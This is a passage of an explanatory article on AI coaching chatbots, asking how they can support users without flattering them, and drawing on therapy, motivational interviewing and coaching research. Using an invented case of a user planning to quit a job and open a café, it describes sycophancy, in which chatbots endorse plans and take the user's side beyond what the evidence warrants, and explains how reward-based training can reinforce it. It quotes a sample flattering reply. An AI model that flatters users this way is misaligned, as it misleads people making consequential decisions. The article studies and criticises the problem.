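# AI coaching products and the line between encouragement and flattery

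## What AI coaching products are and what counts as flattery

An AI coach is a chatbot that people use to set goals, make decisions and change habits. Some companies build and sell chatbots for this purpose. Others offer wellness companions, which provide emotional support or company without claiming to treat any illness. Many people take the same questions to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. All of these products run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next, and the same problem arises with each. People who talk about a plan or a quarrel usually hope for support, which can help them do hard things. But a chatbot that calls every plan wise and every grievance fair doesn't help someone whose plan is bad, even though that person may enjoy the conversation.

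### The products and their users

Purpose is a current example of an AI coach. The self-help author Mark Manson and the entrepreneur Raj Singh founded it in 2025. By March 2026 roughly 50,000 people had joined, according to Observer's *Self-Help Expert Mark Manson Creates App* (2026), and about one in four of them paid for a subscription, at $20 a month or $150 a year. Employers buy AI coaches too. Valence (2026) puts its workplace coach, Nadia, in nearly 100 of the 500 largest US companies. The payroll company ADP (2026), which has invested in Valence, tried Nadia with more than 1,000 people and counted over 60,800 coaching interactions, or about 60 each. (Someone who wants help deciding whether to resign might pause before asking a coach that their employer pays for.)

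Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend, is probably the best-known wellness companion. Its maker, Luka, reports more than 42 million users. MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) gives the company's February 2026 figure as over 30 million. Neither figure separates people who still talk to the app from people who tried it once. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, 2026) gives fuller data for Ebb, the companion inside the meditation app Headspace, where Callahan works. Between October 2024 and October 2025, 393,969 members used Ebb, but only about 15% of the 240,720 who used its first version were active in an average month. Callahan also asked members what role they wanted such a tool to play, and 30% chose a coach to help set and achieve goals, so the line between a companion and a coach depends as much on marketing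 as on use.

General-purpose assistants have far more users. CTV News reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. The research firm Sacra gives a newer figure of 1.2 billion, which it attributes to an OpenAI product lead speaking on November 2.

Most of those people want a recipe or a piece of code. Estimates of how many want advice about their lives depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support. The share who said they used them for companionship was 4%, according to The Next Web (2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found 27% in May, but it counted all social and emotional use, including role-play, and surveyed only adults who use the internet.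 Even Pew's 10% comes to more than 25 million Americans, several hundred times the number who had joined Purpose.

Of the 1,000 social and emotional users in the Elon survey's sample, 39% had used a chatbot to think through their career or education, and 41% had used one to explore major financial questions. Slightly more than half agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Users often raise work, money and a disagreement at home in the same message.

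### Validating a feeling without endorsing a plan

In an invented example, a chatbot user has saved enough for four months of living costs and wants to resign next week to open a café. Their partner has doubts, and the user describes the partner as "just negative". The user asks the chatbot whether the plan is brave. They mention no budget, lease or experience of running a café, and they don't report what the partner said.

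Encouragement is support for a person's effort or ability that the evidence about that person warrants. Saving four months of living costs takes discipline, and a chatbot can truthfully say so. But the message contains no evidence about whether the user would make a good café owner, so the chatbot can't truthfully tell them they will.

Validation is telling a person that their feelings make sense in their situation. The term comes from psychotherapy, particularly from Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, used Linehan's definition in an experiment. They had 126 students listen to recordings in which the listener's mother rejects them over poor marks, or the listener blunders through a job interview. The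 students then rated their emotions. A computer showed each student a message that named their strongest emotion but did not address whether the mother was being fair. The validating message added that 90% of others had reported similarly, and the invalidating message that only 10% had.

That judgement would have been endorsement, which is telling a person that their belief, action or plan is right. In the café case, "it hurts when someone you love doesn't share your excitement" validates the user's feeling, while "your partner is holding you back" endorses the user's account of a person who isn't there to give their own. It is easy to move from validation to endorsement without noticing. "You're right to feel hurt by that negativity" responds to a feeling but also accepts the user's verdict on the partner.

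Therapists don't always use the narrow sense of validation. Kuo and colleagues also quote a broader description, finding the truth in what people feel "and think", which includes beliefs. The narrow sense is more useful for judging a chatbot because it leaves the plan open for discussion. Similarly, the therapist in Linehan's therapy balances validation with pressure to change.

Telling the user to go ahead might be the right advice if they had two years of savings, a costed plan and a partner whose worries they had already answered. Flattery is praise or endorsement that someone gives because it pleases, whether or not it is warranted, so even a true compliment can be flattery if the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true.

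Flattery by a language model is easier to judge from patterns in its replies than from motives, which one can at least guess at in a human. The usual word for the pattern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user beyond what the evidence warrants. A single reply can't establish a tendency, so one would have to check whether the chatbot still says "brave" when the user has four weeks of savings instead of four months.

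Researchers agree on roughly this definition but measure different things. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* that earlier work has counted agreement with false statements, approval of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their politics, and failure to question how they framed a request. Their own measure is active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. This is simpler to build into an experiment, but it ignores whether the affirmation is warranted, since a chatbot that always affirms users will also affirm those who are right.

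Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, faced the same problem when it studied requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. It used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the signs the classifier checked for: willingness to push back, holding a position when the user objects, praise in proportion to an idea's merit, and frankness regardless of what the person wants to hear. Only the sign about praise refers directly to merit, so a chatbot that was merely contrary could do quite well on the other three.

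A chatbot can also fail by being contrary. A challenge is a reply that questions a person's account, belief or plan, or puts an unwelcome fact before them. Confrontation is a direct and forceful challenge, in which the helper argues against the client or presses them to admit a fault. A missed challenge occurs when a chatbot endorses a plan that informed judges agree it should have challenged, such as when it tells the café user that the plan sounds great. An unwarranted challenge occurs when it challenges someone such judges agree it should have supported, such as when it interrogates the better-prepared user who has two years of savings.

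### Warmth and agreement

Warmth belongs to the tone of a reply and agreement to its content, so a designer can set them separately and make a chatbot kinder without making it less honest. Ibrahim and colleagues separated tone from agreement in three chatbots they built for their experiments. One agreed with users' views, one stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and one questioned the views and offered counterarguments. All three had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style.

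Identical instructions don't guarantee that users feel the same warmth. People may hear agreement as kindness, and participants rated the agreeing chatbot higher than the impartial one on emotional support. But making a chatbot colder doesn't make it more honest, because a curt endorsement of a user's plan to resign would be as sycophantic as an enthusiastic one.

Three possible replies to the café user show the difference. Here is a flattering one:

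> "Yes, this is so brave! Most people only ever dream of opening a place of their own. You are clearly ready, so hand in your notice and don't let anyone's negativity hold you back."

The last sentence is the harmful part. The text before it is pleasant and fairly empty, but nothing the user wrote supports "clearly ready," and the advice to resign follows from that claim. In the same sentence, the coach also sides with the user against the partner in passing.

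A harsh reply might run:

> "No, it's reckless. Four months of savings isn't much for a new business, and your partner has noticed that even if you haven't. People who talk like this usually want to escape a job, not run a café."

The point about savings is reasonable and belongs in any honest answer. The last sentence is again what makes the reply harsh, because it states a guess about the user's motives as fact. The user can't do anything with it except feel insulted. It is also no better supported than "clearly ready" was, so there is little reason to think the harsh reply is the more honest one.

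Supportive honesty means replies that respect the person and acknowledge their feelings while stating what the evidence supports. For instance:

> "You sound excited about this, and it makes sense that it hurts when your partner isn't. Saving four months of living costs took discipline, and going after this may well be brave. But on what you've told me, I wouldn't resign next week, because your savings have to last until the café can pay you, and that could take longer than four months. What exactly is your partner worried about? Before you give notice, let's work out what the café would cost to open and how long you could manage without a wage."

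The third sentence gives the user a clear answer about next week and a reason they can check. Without it, the reply would be kind and sensible but evasive, and the user could resign on Monday believing that the chatbot had approved. The reply doesn't judge the café itself, and shouldn't on so little information. It doesn't judge the partner's view either, since the user has given only one side.

### Training and the working alliance

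A chatbot's training largely determines which of these replies it produces. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then trains it to imitate example replies that people have written or selected. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies to a message, each reply receives a score called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more frequent. The score may come from people who compare replies, from a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer, or from checks against written rules. If the people comparing replies like the flattering café reply best, and nothing else in the score counts against it, the model will tend to flatter more, even though no one intended it. A company that builds a coaching app often does none of this training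 itself. It can take an existing model and add a prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages.

A reply also affects the user's relationship with the chatbot. Psychotherapy and coaching researchers call the part of a relationship that concerns the work the "working alliance". It consists of the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals (what the client wants to achieve) and tasks (what the two of them will do to get there). With a chatbot the bond is at best one-sided, but users commonly feel something like it. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 31% of social and emotional users called their chatbot a friend. The flattering café reply might well strengthen that feeling, and the harsh one would probably damage it. Neither reply helps establish a shared goal. The user has asked whether they are brave, but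 hasn't yet made clear whether they mainly want to leave their job or to own a café that is still open in a year.

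## What psychotherapy research says about when to support and when to challenge

Therapists debated when to support clients and when to challenge them long before AI coaches existed. Much of the best evidence comes from treating heavy drinkers, because counsellors usually want a change that the client has mixed feelings about, and researchers can measure how much the client drinks afterwards.

### The 1993 drinking trial

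In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups immediately had a two-session check-up, in which a counsellor assessed their drinking and told them how it compared with other people's. In one group, counsellors used a confrontational style, trying to persuade clients to change and confronting any resistance. In the other, they used a client-centred style, listening, reflecting back what clients said and drawing out clients' own worries. The third group went on a waiting list for the check-up. The same counsellors delivered both styles, as Miller and Rose point out in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), so the trial compared two styles rather than two sets of counsellors.

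In one small trial, drinkers had a check-up in either a client-centred or a confrontational style. Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks and was still down a year later, and those who had the check-up straight away cut down more than those who waited. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) reports that clients in the client-centred group reduced their drinking by 69% and those in the confrontational group by 41%. With so few people, that difference could have arisen by chance, and the trial didn't establish that either style works better.

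The study's best-known result is that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. Coders measured this by counting what each counsellor did on audiotapes of the sessions. The correlation was .65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Clients in the client-centred sessions voiced about twice as many arguments for changing and about half as much resistance, and the clients who resisted most later drank the most.

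Even if the correlation of .65 was based on all 42 drinkers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about .4 and .8. A bigger sample also wouldn't show whether confrontation caused the drinking, because the researchers randomised the style of counselling but not how often a counsellor confronted a particular client. Counsellors may have been most confrontational with the clients who least wanted to change, and those clients would probably have drunk more anyway.

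An older experiment by Patterson and Forgatch (cited in Miller and Rose, and in White and Miller) addresses part of this objection. Therapists switched between directing and listening within a single session, and the same client's resistance rose when they directed and fell when they listened. So pushing people can make them resist. It is less clear that the resistance then keeps them drinking, since it might only be a sign of which clients weren't going to change.

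### How motivational interviewing works

The client-centred style in the trial was an early form of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that the psychologist William Miller first described in 1983. The method grew out of an unexpected result in a 1980 trial, in which nine counsellors gave drinkers the same behaviour therapy while supervisors ranked the counsellors by empathy, meaning their skill at listening and reflecting back what the client meant. Six months later, the share of clients who hadn't improved ranged from none for some counsellors to 75% for the least empathic one. Miller came to think that the client, rather than the counsellor, should voice the arguments for change. Someone who is undecided and hears a counsellor argue one side tends to argue the other.

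The café user wants to resign next week on four months of savings. A counsellor using this method begins with an open question, such as "What would you like your working life to look like in a year?", and then reflects the answer. A simple reflection rephrases it ("You want to get started soon"), and a complex one adds meaning the person has only hinted at ("You want to get started, and you'd like your partner to be with you on it"). The counsellor also affirms the client by pointing out a strength or an effort, asks permission before giving information or advice ("Could I tell you what worries me about the savings?"), and makes clear that the decision is the client's. NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in a US register of tested programmes, adds that the counsellor helps the client notice the gap between what they do now and what they want from life, and works towards an action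 plan the client is willing to commit to.

In *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016) looked at how each of these moves affects the client's next remark. They transcribed 92 sessions with students whose college had sent them to counselling after an incident involving alcohol, and coders labelled all 29,673 utterances. Change talk is a client's own argument for changing, such as "I'll cut back on weekends." Sustain talk is an argument for carrying on, such as "Drinking helps me to relax and meet people." The table shows the percentage of client replies immediately after each therapist behaviour that were change talk or sustain talk. The remaining replies were unrelated to changing the drinking.

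| Therapist behaviour | Change talk came next | Sustain talk came next |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 41% | 20% |
| Affirming | 40% | 5% |
| Complex reflection | 37% | 16% |
| Simple reflection | 37% | 16% |
| Closed question | 23% | 7% |
| Giving information | 15% | 6% |

Open questions and reflections raised both change talk and sustain talk above chance levels; that is, they got students talking about their drinking. Closed questions and giving information lowered both. Affirming was the only behaviour that raised change talk and lowered sustain talk.

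The coding manual counts anything positive or complimentary as affirming, and gives "You're a very resourceful person" as an example. Apodaca and colleagues use a narrower sense in their explanation, suggesting that an affirmation acknowledges qualities or actions of the client that support the change. On that account, "You've saved four months of living costs towards this" is an affirmation because it names something the person did that bears on their goal, whereas "You're so brave" is praise, a judgement of the person that they can't check. Affirmation in the narrow sense is close to encouragement, but the coders put it in the same category as praise, so it isn't possible to tell from the figures which of them helped.

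People may also be reluctant to contradict someone who has just complimented them, so the drop in sustain talk could be politeness. Among these students, sustain talk predicted heavier drinking later, but change talk didn't predict lighter drinking, and the sessions did not clearly outperform a less intensive intervention.

Motivational interviewing has a better but uneven record elsewhere. By 2009 researchers had published more than 200 trials of it, with good results for problem drinking, gambling, diet and diabetes management, among others. Miller and Rose also list trials that found no benefit, including some on smoking, drug use and eating disorders, and trials in which it worked at some clinics but not others. In Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients at nine sites, four sessions based on motivational interviewing did about as well as twelve sessions of either of two other treatments.

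An AI coach can't copy all of motivational interviewing, because the method assumes that everyone knows which direction counts as improvement. For a heavy drinker, change means drinking less, but for the café user it would mean resigning, and a coach that drew out and reflected every argument for change would help them talk themselves into it. Other research that Apodaca and colleagues cite found that reflecting change talk brings more change talk, and reflecting sustain talk brings more sustain talk. A coach therefore pushes people in one direction or the other by choosing what to reflect, even when it gives no opinion. If it doesn't know whether someone should resign, it ought to reflect their doubts as well as their hopes.

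### The dispute over confrontation

American addiction treatment took the opposite approach for decades. In 1958 Charles Dederich, a former drinker, founded Synanon, a community in California where addicts attacked and ridiculed one another in group sessions to strip away their excuses. By the mid-1970s more than 500 US programmes had modelled themselves on it. Their staff believed that only force could break through addicts' denial. This attitude reached companies too. In one case from 1983, a medical director told an executive who denied having a drinking problem to "shut up and listen", on the grounds that alcoholics are liars.

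White and Miller argue that this belief confirmed itself. Researchers have never found a personality that addicts share, but almost anyone becomes defensive when accused. A counsellor who expects denial and attacks it will often see it, and conclude that the client needs more confrontation. If resistance also predicts failure to change, treatments that provoke resistance should work poorly.

A review of four decades of trials found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps. When a Norwegian clinic added an intensive encounter group to the treatment of some of its 46 patients, those patients did no better than the rest. In another trial, clients dropped out of a confrontational group four times as often as out of a behavioural one. A Dallas hospital randomly assigned 137 older veterans to a programme with empathic staff or one that confronted them with their past failures. A year later,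 the abstinence rate was more than twice as high in the empathic programme. In a further trial, judges randomly assigned some drunk drivers to hear from people who had been injured or bereaved by other drunk drivers. Nobody shouted at the offenders, but they left feeling ashamed and guilty, and those with earlier offences reoffended more often than similar offenders who hadn't attended.

These trials are strong evidence against humiliating people, but much weaker evidence against milder forms of challenge. Most found no difference between treatments, which is weaker than finding harm, and many were small. They also compared whole programmes. The empathic staff in Dallas both avoided confrontation and worked to build up patients' self-esteem, and either could explain the result. Miller also had a stake in the question, because he invented the main rival to confrontation. One study in the review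 did include what its researchers called gentle confrontation, combined with persuasion and health education. It found no significant difference in drinking, but it didn't assign patients at random.

*Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing* (Polcin, 2006) argues that the reaction against confrontation went too far. Counsellors learned motivational interviewing as the opposite of confrontation, so many of them listened too much and neglected the parts of the method that steer the client. Polcin proposes defining confrontation by its subject, the harm a person may suffer from their drinking or drug use. He argues that confrontation in this sense is an essential part of motivational interviewing.

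White and Miller end up closer to this than their title suggests. They point out that "confront" literally means to come face to face, and they treat helping clients face their situation as a goal that a counsellor can reach by gentle means. One of their examples is a letter that shows heavy drinkers how their drinking compares with other people's, which has reduced drinking without any personal contact. Neither side defends ridicule or thinks a counsellor should keep quiet about the danger. They differ over how directly the counsellor should state it, and the old trials weren't designed to settle that. Most of what Polcin defends would count as challenge rather than confrontation.

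### Clients who resist being directed

How much directness helps seems to depend on the client. When people feel that someone is threatening one of their freedoms, they feel driven to win it back. Psychologists call this state reactance, and some people enter it much more readily than others.

In *Less directiveness by therapists improves drinking outcomes of reactant clients*, Karno and Longabaugh (2005) had observers watch videotapes of therapy sessions with 141 people in treatment for alcoholism. The observers rated how directive the therapist was and how reactant the client was, meaning how much the client argued, changed the subject and responded negatively. Directiveness included confrontation, closed questions, interpretations, advice, education and introducing new topics, as Saitz explains in *Talking With Patients Resistant to Changing Their Drinking*. Clients with medium or high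 reactance drank more in the year after treatment if their therapist had been more directive. For clients with low reactance, directiveness made no difference.

Karno, Longabaugh and Herbeck (2009), in *Patient reactance as a moderator of the effect of therapist structure*, tried to repeat the result with 247 patients and only partly succeeded. It appeared again among the 122 in aftercare (follow-up care after an earlier treatment), but not among the 125 starting outpatient treatment. The researchers suggest that structure may harm reactant patients only later in recovery. The effect may also be less general than it first looked.

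Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011), in *Resistance/Reactance Level*, pooled 12 studies with 1,102 patients and found that patients high in reactance did better with less directive therapy, while those low in reactance did better with more directive therapy. The advantage of a good match was .82 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. However, at least three of the publications, which reported some of the largest effects, drew on clients of a single trial, Project MATCH, and probably counted some people more than once. Several other studies inferred a patient's reactance from their diagnosis, or a therapist's directiveness from the name of the treatment. *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network*, a study of patients in Argentina, cites another meta-analysis from Beutler's group that found the same pattern in 1,208 patients.

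The size of the effect is doubtful, but its direction is fairly consistent, which suggests that a coach should not be equally blunt with everyone. If the coach asks the café user whether they have priced a lease, one user might reply with a figure, while another might reply, "Why does everyone assume I haven't thought about this?" Plain advice will probably do the first user no harm and may help. With the second, the coach would do better to ask what they have already worked out, then return to the savings once they are no longer defensive.

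### Validation alongside a demand for change

Dialectical behaviour therapy is the best-known attempt to combine support and challenge in one treatment. Many of its patients have emotions that flare up quickly and take a long time to settle, and some are suicidal, so their therapists can't simply accept things as they are. But a patient who hears only demands for change may take them to mean that their feelings are wrong. The therapist therefore validates the patient's emotional reaction while still asking them to act differently. According to the theory Kuo and colleagues set out, validation calms the emotion enough for the patient to learn and use new ways of handling it. Invalidation, which means telling someone that they have misread their own experience, should intensify the emotion and make learning harder.

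Experiments provide stronger evidence that invalidation upsets people than that validation calms them. In a study by Shenk and Fruzzetti, students received validating or invalidating feedback while working on a stressful maths task. Invalidating feedback increased their negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance, a sweat-based measure of arousal. Validating feedback lowered their heart rate but didn't significantly change how bad they felt. In another experiment, validating feedback did no better than neutral feedback, while invalidating feedback raised heart rate. The clearest benefit of validation came from interviews with people who had back pain, who became less frustrated and angry after validating responses and more so after invalidating ones.

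Kuo and colleagues tested whether it matters which emotion the listener validates. In their experiment with the recorded rejections, students who had more trouble managing their emotions felt a bigger lift when the computer validated shame or sadness, and a smaller one when it validated fear. The researchers also predicted that validating anger would make people feel worse, because anger tends to come with certainty about who is to blame. That would matter for an AI coach because people often bring it their quarrels. But only eight students named anger or disgust as their strongest emotion before the validating message, too few to test the prediction.

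All these experiments measured reactions over minutes. They give a coach good reason not to tell people that their feelings are mistaken, and some reason to acknowledge those feelings before raising a problem. None tested whether people are then more willing to change their plans.

### When challenge seems to help

Support alone has limits. *B4 findings alcohol matrix*, a guide to research on alcohol treatment, describes a 2009 US study of counsellors whose clients mostly depended on alcohol or cocaine. Good working relationships led to better results, but the counsellors who built the very best relationships were not on average the most effective. The guide lists the study under the question of whether therapists can be too accommodating. Research suggests that a challenge is more likely to help under four conditions, though the evidence for them varies a great deal.

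A challenge seems to go better when the person also feels understood. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues (2018) recorded 24 sessions between five therapists and their clients, along with heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. They rated each of 694 therapist responses to clients for both empathy and challenge, since one response can contain both. Clients' skin conductance was lower in sessions with more empathy and tended to be higher in sessions with more challenge. Heart rates fell and positive expressions increased when a session contained a lot of both or little of either, so sessions with a lot of empathy and hardly any challenge were not the most comfortable. The study covered only five therapist-client pairs, and a client can be calm without having made progress.

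In an experiment reported in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026) asked 972 adults in Israel to read about a first therapy session in which the therapist responded either with validation or in a more directive and challenging way. Readers of the validating response felt more recognised and less pressured, and were more willing to continue. The researchers note that a therapist can be challenging yet respectful, but no group read a response that combined validation with challenge, which is the kind an honest coach would want to give. Flattery might also score very well on willingness to continue. There is good evidence that empathy helps clients, but only thin evidence for the plausible idea that it makes challenge work better.

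The person also has to be able to tolerate the challenge. The best support for this comes from studies of reactance, which provide moderate evidence that strong direction backfires with people who resist it. *Therapeutic Collaboration in Career Construction Counseling* (Silva, Taveira and colleagues, 2022) describes how a counsellor can tell whether a client is tolerating a challenge. In the model it uses, a challenge has worked when the client takes the new idea further or revises their own view. It has gone too far, or missed, when the client defends their position, changes the subject or answers sarcastically. A client who merely agrees is staying where they feel safe, so "good point, thanks" from the café user would be no sign that they had reconsidered. These signs are useful, but the evidence behind them is weak, because the researchers applied the model to only six career clients and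 counted all of them as successes, which left no failures for comparison.

Challenge is more likely to work when it targets a belief that is open to question. In *Qualitative Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experiences of Metacognitive Therapy*, Cherry, Salmon and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had received six sessions of metacognitive therapy, a treatment for persistent worry. Standard cognitive behavioural therapy disputes negative thoughts, but a cancer survivor's fear that the disease will return may be realistic. Metacognitive therapy leaves that fear alone and challenges the belief that one can't stop worrying about it. The patients who finished were enthusiastic, and feeling "challenged" by the psychologist to think differently was central to their accounts. Many had at first doubted that such a brief therapy could help.

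These patients liked being challenged, though people often assume the opposite. But this is weak evidence that the challenge made them better, because the trial had no comparison group and only two of the seven people who dropped out gave an interview. The principle does fit the café case. The partner's worry about money may be quite accurate, so a coach would do better to challenge the user's assumption that the partner is "just negative" than to talk the user out of the worry.

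The fourth condition, asking permission first, has the least evidence. The manual that Apodaca and colleagues used classes voicing a concern about a client's plan as consistent with motivational interviewing only if the therapist asked first. Yet across all 92 sessions, therapists with 30 hours of training in the method asked permission to raise a concern only twice, and raised one without asking 11 times. They gave advice with permission 18 times and without it 48 times. These numbers were too small to test whether asking made any difference. Asking is easy for a coach, but the café user might say no. If the coach then didn't mention the savings, the user would resign without hearing the most important fact.

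## What coaching and feedback research says about praise, criticism and the relationship

Most people who use an AI coach have no illness to treat, so studies of human coaching are more relevant to them than trials with heavy drinkers or suicidal patients. Coaching researchers have mostly studied the relationship between coach and client, and much less what a coach should say. Feedback research, mainly from schools and workplaces, fills part of that gap because it compares ways of giving praise and criticism.

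### The relationship and the results

Researchers usually measure the working alliance with a questionnaire in which clients rate statements about the bond ("I believe my coach is genuinely concerned for my welfare"), the goals of the sessions and the tasks. *The relationship between working alliance and client outcomes in coaching* (Graßmann, Schölmerich and Schermuly, 2020) combined 27 samples covering 3,563 coaching processes. The average correlation between alliance and outcomes was .41, with a 95% confidence interval from .34 to .48. It ranged from .32 to .64 depending on the outcome and was strongest for changes in how clients felt and thought. A stronger alliance also went with fewer unwanted side effects (−.29). The type of client, the coach's expertise and the number of sessions made no difference to the correlation between alliance and outcomes.

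A correlation of .41 means that alliance statistically accounts for about 17% of the variation in outcomes, which is a lot for one questionnaire. But in *New findings on the effectiveness of the coaching relationship*, de Haan, Molyn and Nilsson argue that it may be a mistake to conclude from this that a coach who builds a better relationship gets better results.

*Active Ingredients*, by de Haan and Molyn, draws on two trials. In one, at a global healthcare company, 89 women leaders received coaching while 72 waited for it. The other randomly assigned 105 business students to six coaching sessions and another 105 to a waiting list, and questioned them at eight points. Coaching had large effects of around one standard deviation in both trials, and the leaders' line managers also saw the improvement. Among the students, a stronger alliance with the coach was associated with higher ratings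 of effectiveness from the beginning, but it did not predict how much those ratings rose afterwards.

Suppose Ana rates the effectiveness of her coaching at 5 out of 7 after the first session and 6 after the last, while Ben's ratings go from 3 to 4. Ana also reports a stronger alliance with her coach. At either point, the stronger alliance accompanies the higher rating. Yet both gained one point, so Ana's better relationship brought her no extra progress. Most earlier studies measured alliance only once, so they couldn't distinguish this pattern from one in which a better relationship improved the results.

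De Haan and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire mainly measures the client, particularly how readily that person feels at ease with a helper. If it measured something coach and client shared, their ratings should roughly agree, but they hardly correlate. The researchers also suggest a halo effect, in which a client who finds coaching useful rates every aspect of it highly, including whatever techniques the questionnaire lists.

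This explanation is plausible but not proven. Clients can't rate the alliance until after the first session, so if a good first meeting improved both the relationship and the results, the starting figures already included that improvement. The sample of 105 students may also have been too small to detect a weak effect. Therapy research is mixed. One study that measured alliance and outcome four times found a small link, while another found that alliance predicted improvement from session to session. The relationship may well matter, but a client's rating of it is poor evidence that the coaching is working.

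This is a problem for companies that sell AI coaches, because they see ratings and renewals long before they can tell whether users' lives have improved. If de Haan and colleagues are right, those figures partly measure how hopeful users were at the start. An app could even raise its average rating by driving sceptics away. Asking users whether the coach helped them reach their goals wouldn't solve this, since the halo effect would bias those answers too.

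Coaching trials suggest how large the gap can be. In a meta-analysis of 37 randomised trials, de Haan and Nilsson (2023), in *What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching?*, estimated an average benefit of .59 standard deviations, with signs that unpublished failures had inflated it. Effects were larger when clients reported their own results than when other people observed them. De Haan and colleagues also describe a study of 469 managers, all of whom received feedback from the people around them and 227 of whom had coaching as well. Their bosses, peers and staff saw similar improvement in both groups. Only the coached managers rated themselves as having improved. (The study didn't assign managers at random, and the coached group had less experience of leadership.)

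The bond also tends to correlate less with outcomes than agreement on goals and tasks, and it is probably the part that flattery strengthens most easily. A team that uses an alliance questionnaire should therefore look at the scores for bond, goals and tasks separately. If a new version of the coach raises the bond score but leaves agreement on goals unchanged, users may simply be enjoying the compliments.

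### What experienced coaches do in a first session

Using observers can avoid some of the problems with clients' ratings. *Creating high-quality coaching conversations* (Ianiro-Dahm and de Haan, 2026) analysed videos of 90 first sessions, each 20 minutes long, that experienced coaches held for an accreditation exam. Coach and client had never met, and the clients brought real concerns. Trained student raters timed how long the coach's manner was friendly, dominant or submissive, counted particular kinds of remark and judged the alliance. Accreditors scored the coach's performance, taking the client's feedback into account.

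The table shows how often some of these behaviours occurred and how they correlated with the bond and the performance score. With 90 sessions, correlations weaker than about .2 in either direction could easily be due to chance.

| Coach's behaviour | Average per session | Correlation with bond | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly manner | 4.0 minutes | .34 | .36 |
| Manner both friendly and dominant | 1.6 minutes | .33 | .22 |
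| Submissive manner | 1.6 minutes | −.26 | −.12 |
| Simple reflections | 2.1 times | .14 | .36 |
| Complex reflections | 6.0 times | .02 | .25 |
| Spoken appreciation | 0.5 times | .12 | .05 |

"Dominant" here means self-assured and direct, and "submissive" means hesitant or subservient. Only a manner that was both friendly and dominant was associated with higher scores on all three parts of the alliance and on performance. One would also want this warmth without deference from a coach that has to tell someone their savings are too small. On average, coaches spoke for only about 7 of the 20 minutes, and they spent much of that time reflecting back what the client had said.

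Spoken appreciation, such as "Well done", had no detectable connection with either score. Praise may still be useful. Coaches praised clients only about once every two sessions, too rarely for a small effect to show up, and other coaching studies have found that supportive feedback helps. But the result does suggest that a competent first session needs very little praise, and a chatbot that compliments the user even once in a session praises more than these coaches did on average.

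The accreditors judged coaches against their own school's criteria, and nobody checked whether the clients later changed anything. A coach's friendliness may also have influenced the scores for everything else. Coaches showed most of that friendliness through smiles, posture and tone of voice. A text chatbot has none of these, so it can convey friendliness only through its wording.

Complex reflections may be riskier without those signals. In the 27 sessions held by video call, coaches who used more of them had a weaker bond with the client (−.51). They also seemed more hesitant and less warm, which could explain the result, and the sample is small. Still, a chatbot that suggests something the café user hasn't quite said should probably leave room for correction, for example by saying, "It sounds as though leaving the job matters more to you than the café does. Is that right?"

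### The missing evidence on challenge

The raters in the video study had no category for challenge. Coaches often describe challenge as half of what they do, but coaching research rarely separates it from everything else. De Haan and Nilsson mention challenge in their definition of coaching. But when they looked for what made some trials more successful than others, they compared types of outcome, coach and client, the clients' gender and the number of sessions, not how much the coaches challenged their clients.

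In an early attempt to measure challenge, Gettman (2008), in *Executive Coaching as a Developmental Experience*, surveyed 188 coaches and 32 executives about what happens in coaching. The coaches' answers separated challenge into three activities, where she had expected one: questioning the status quo, pushing the client to stretch, and constructive confrontation. A coach could do a lot of one and little of another. For example, asking the café user to estimate costs for the whole first year would stretch them, and pointing out that they have dismissed every one of their partner's worries would confront them. There is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

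Gettman left the question of which coaching activities improve results to later research. Emotional support was the activity most strongly correlated with executives' opinions of their coaching on 14 of the 16 aspects she asked about. But the executives hardly distinguished between activities. Their ratings of the nine activities correlated with one another at .79 on average, compared with .43 for the coaches' ratings, as one would expect if a general liking for the coach influenced every answer. Asking clients how much their coach challenged them therefore won't isolate the effect of challenge, because satisfied clients will probably say "a lot" to that as well.

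A proper test would randomly assign clients to coaching with or without a particular kind of challenge, keep everything else the same and then compare what the clients did. None of the coaching studies above did this. Such a test is hard to run with human coaches, who can't easily switch off one habit, but a designer could run it with a chatbot by changing a few lines of its instructions.

### When feedback makes people do worse

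Researchers have run many experiments of roughly this kind on feedback, though mostly on tasks with a measurable result. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by .41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical performer past about two-thirds of people who received none. (The alliance correlation is also .41 by coincidence; the two numbers are on different scales.) But more than a third of the feedback interventions lowered performance.

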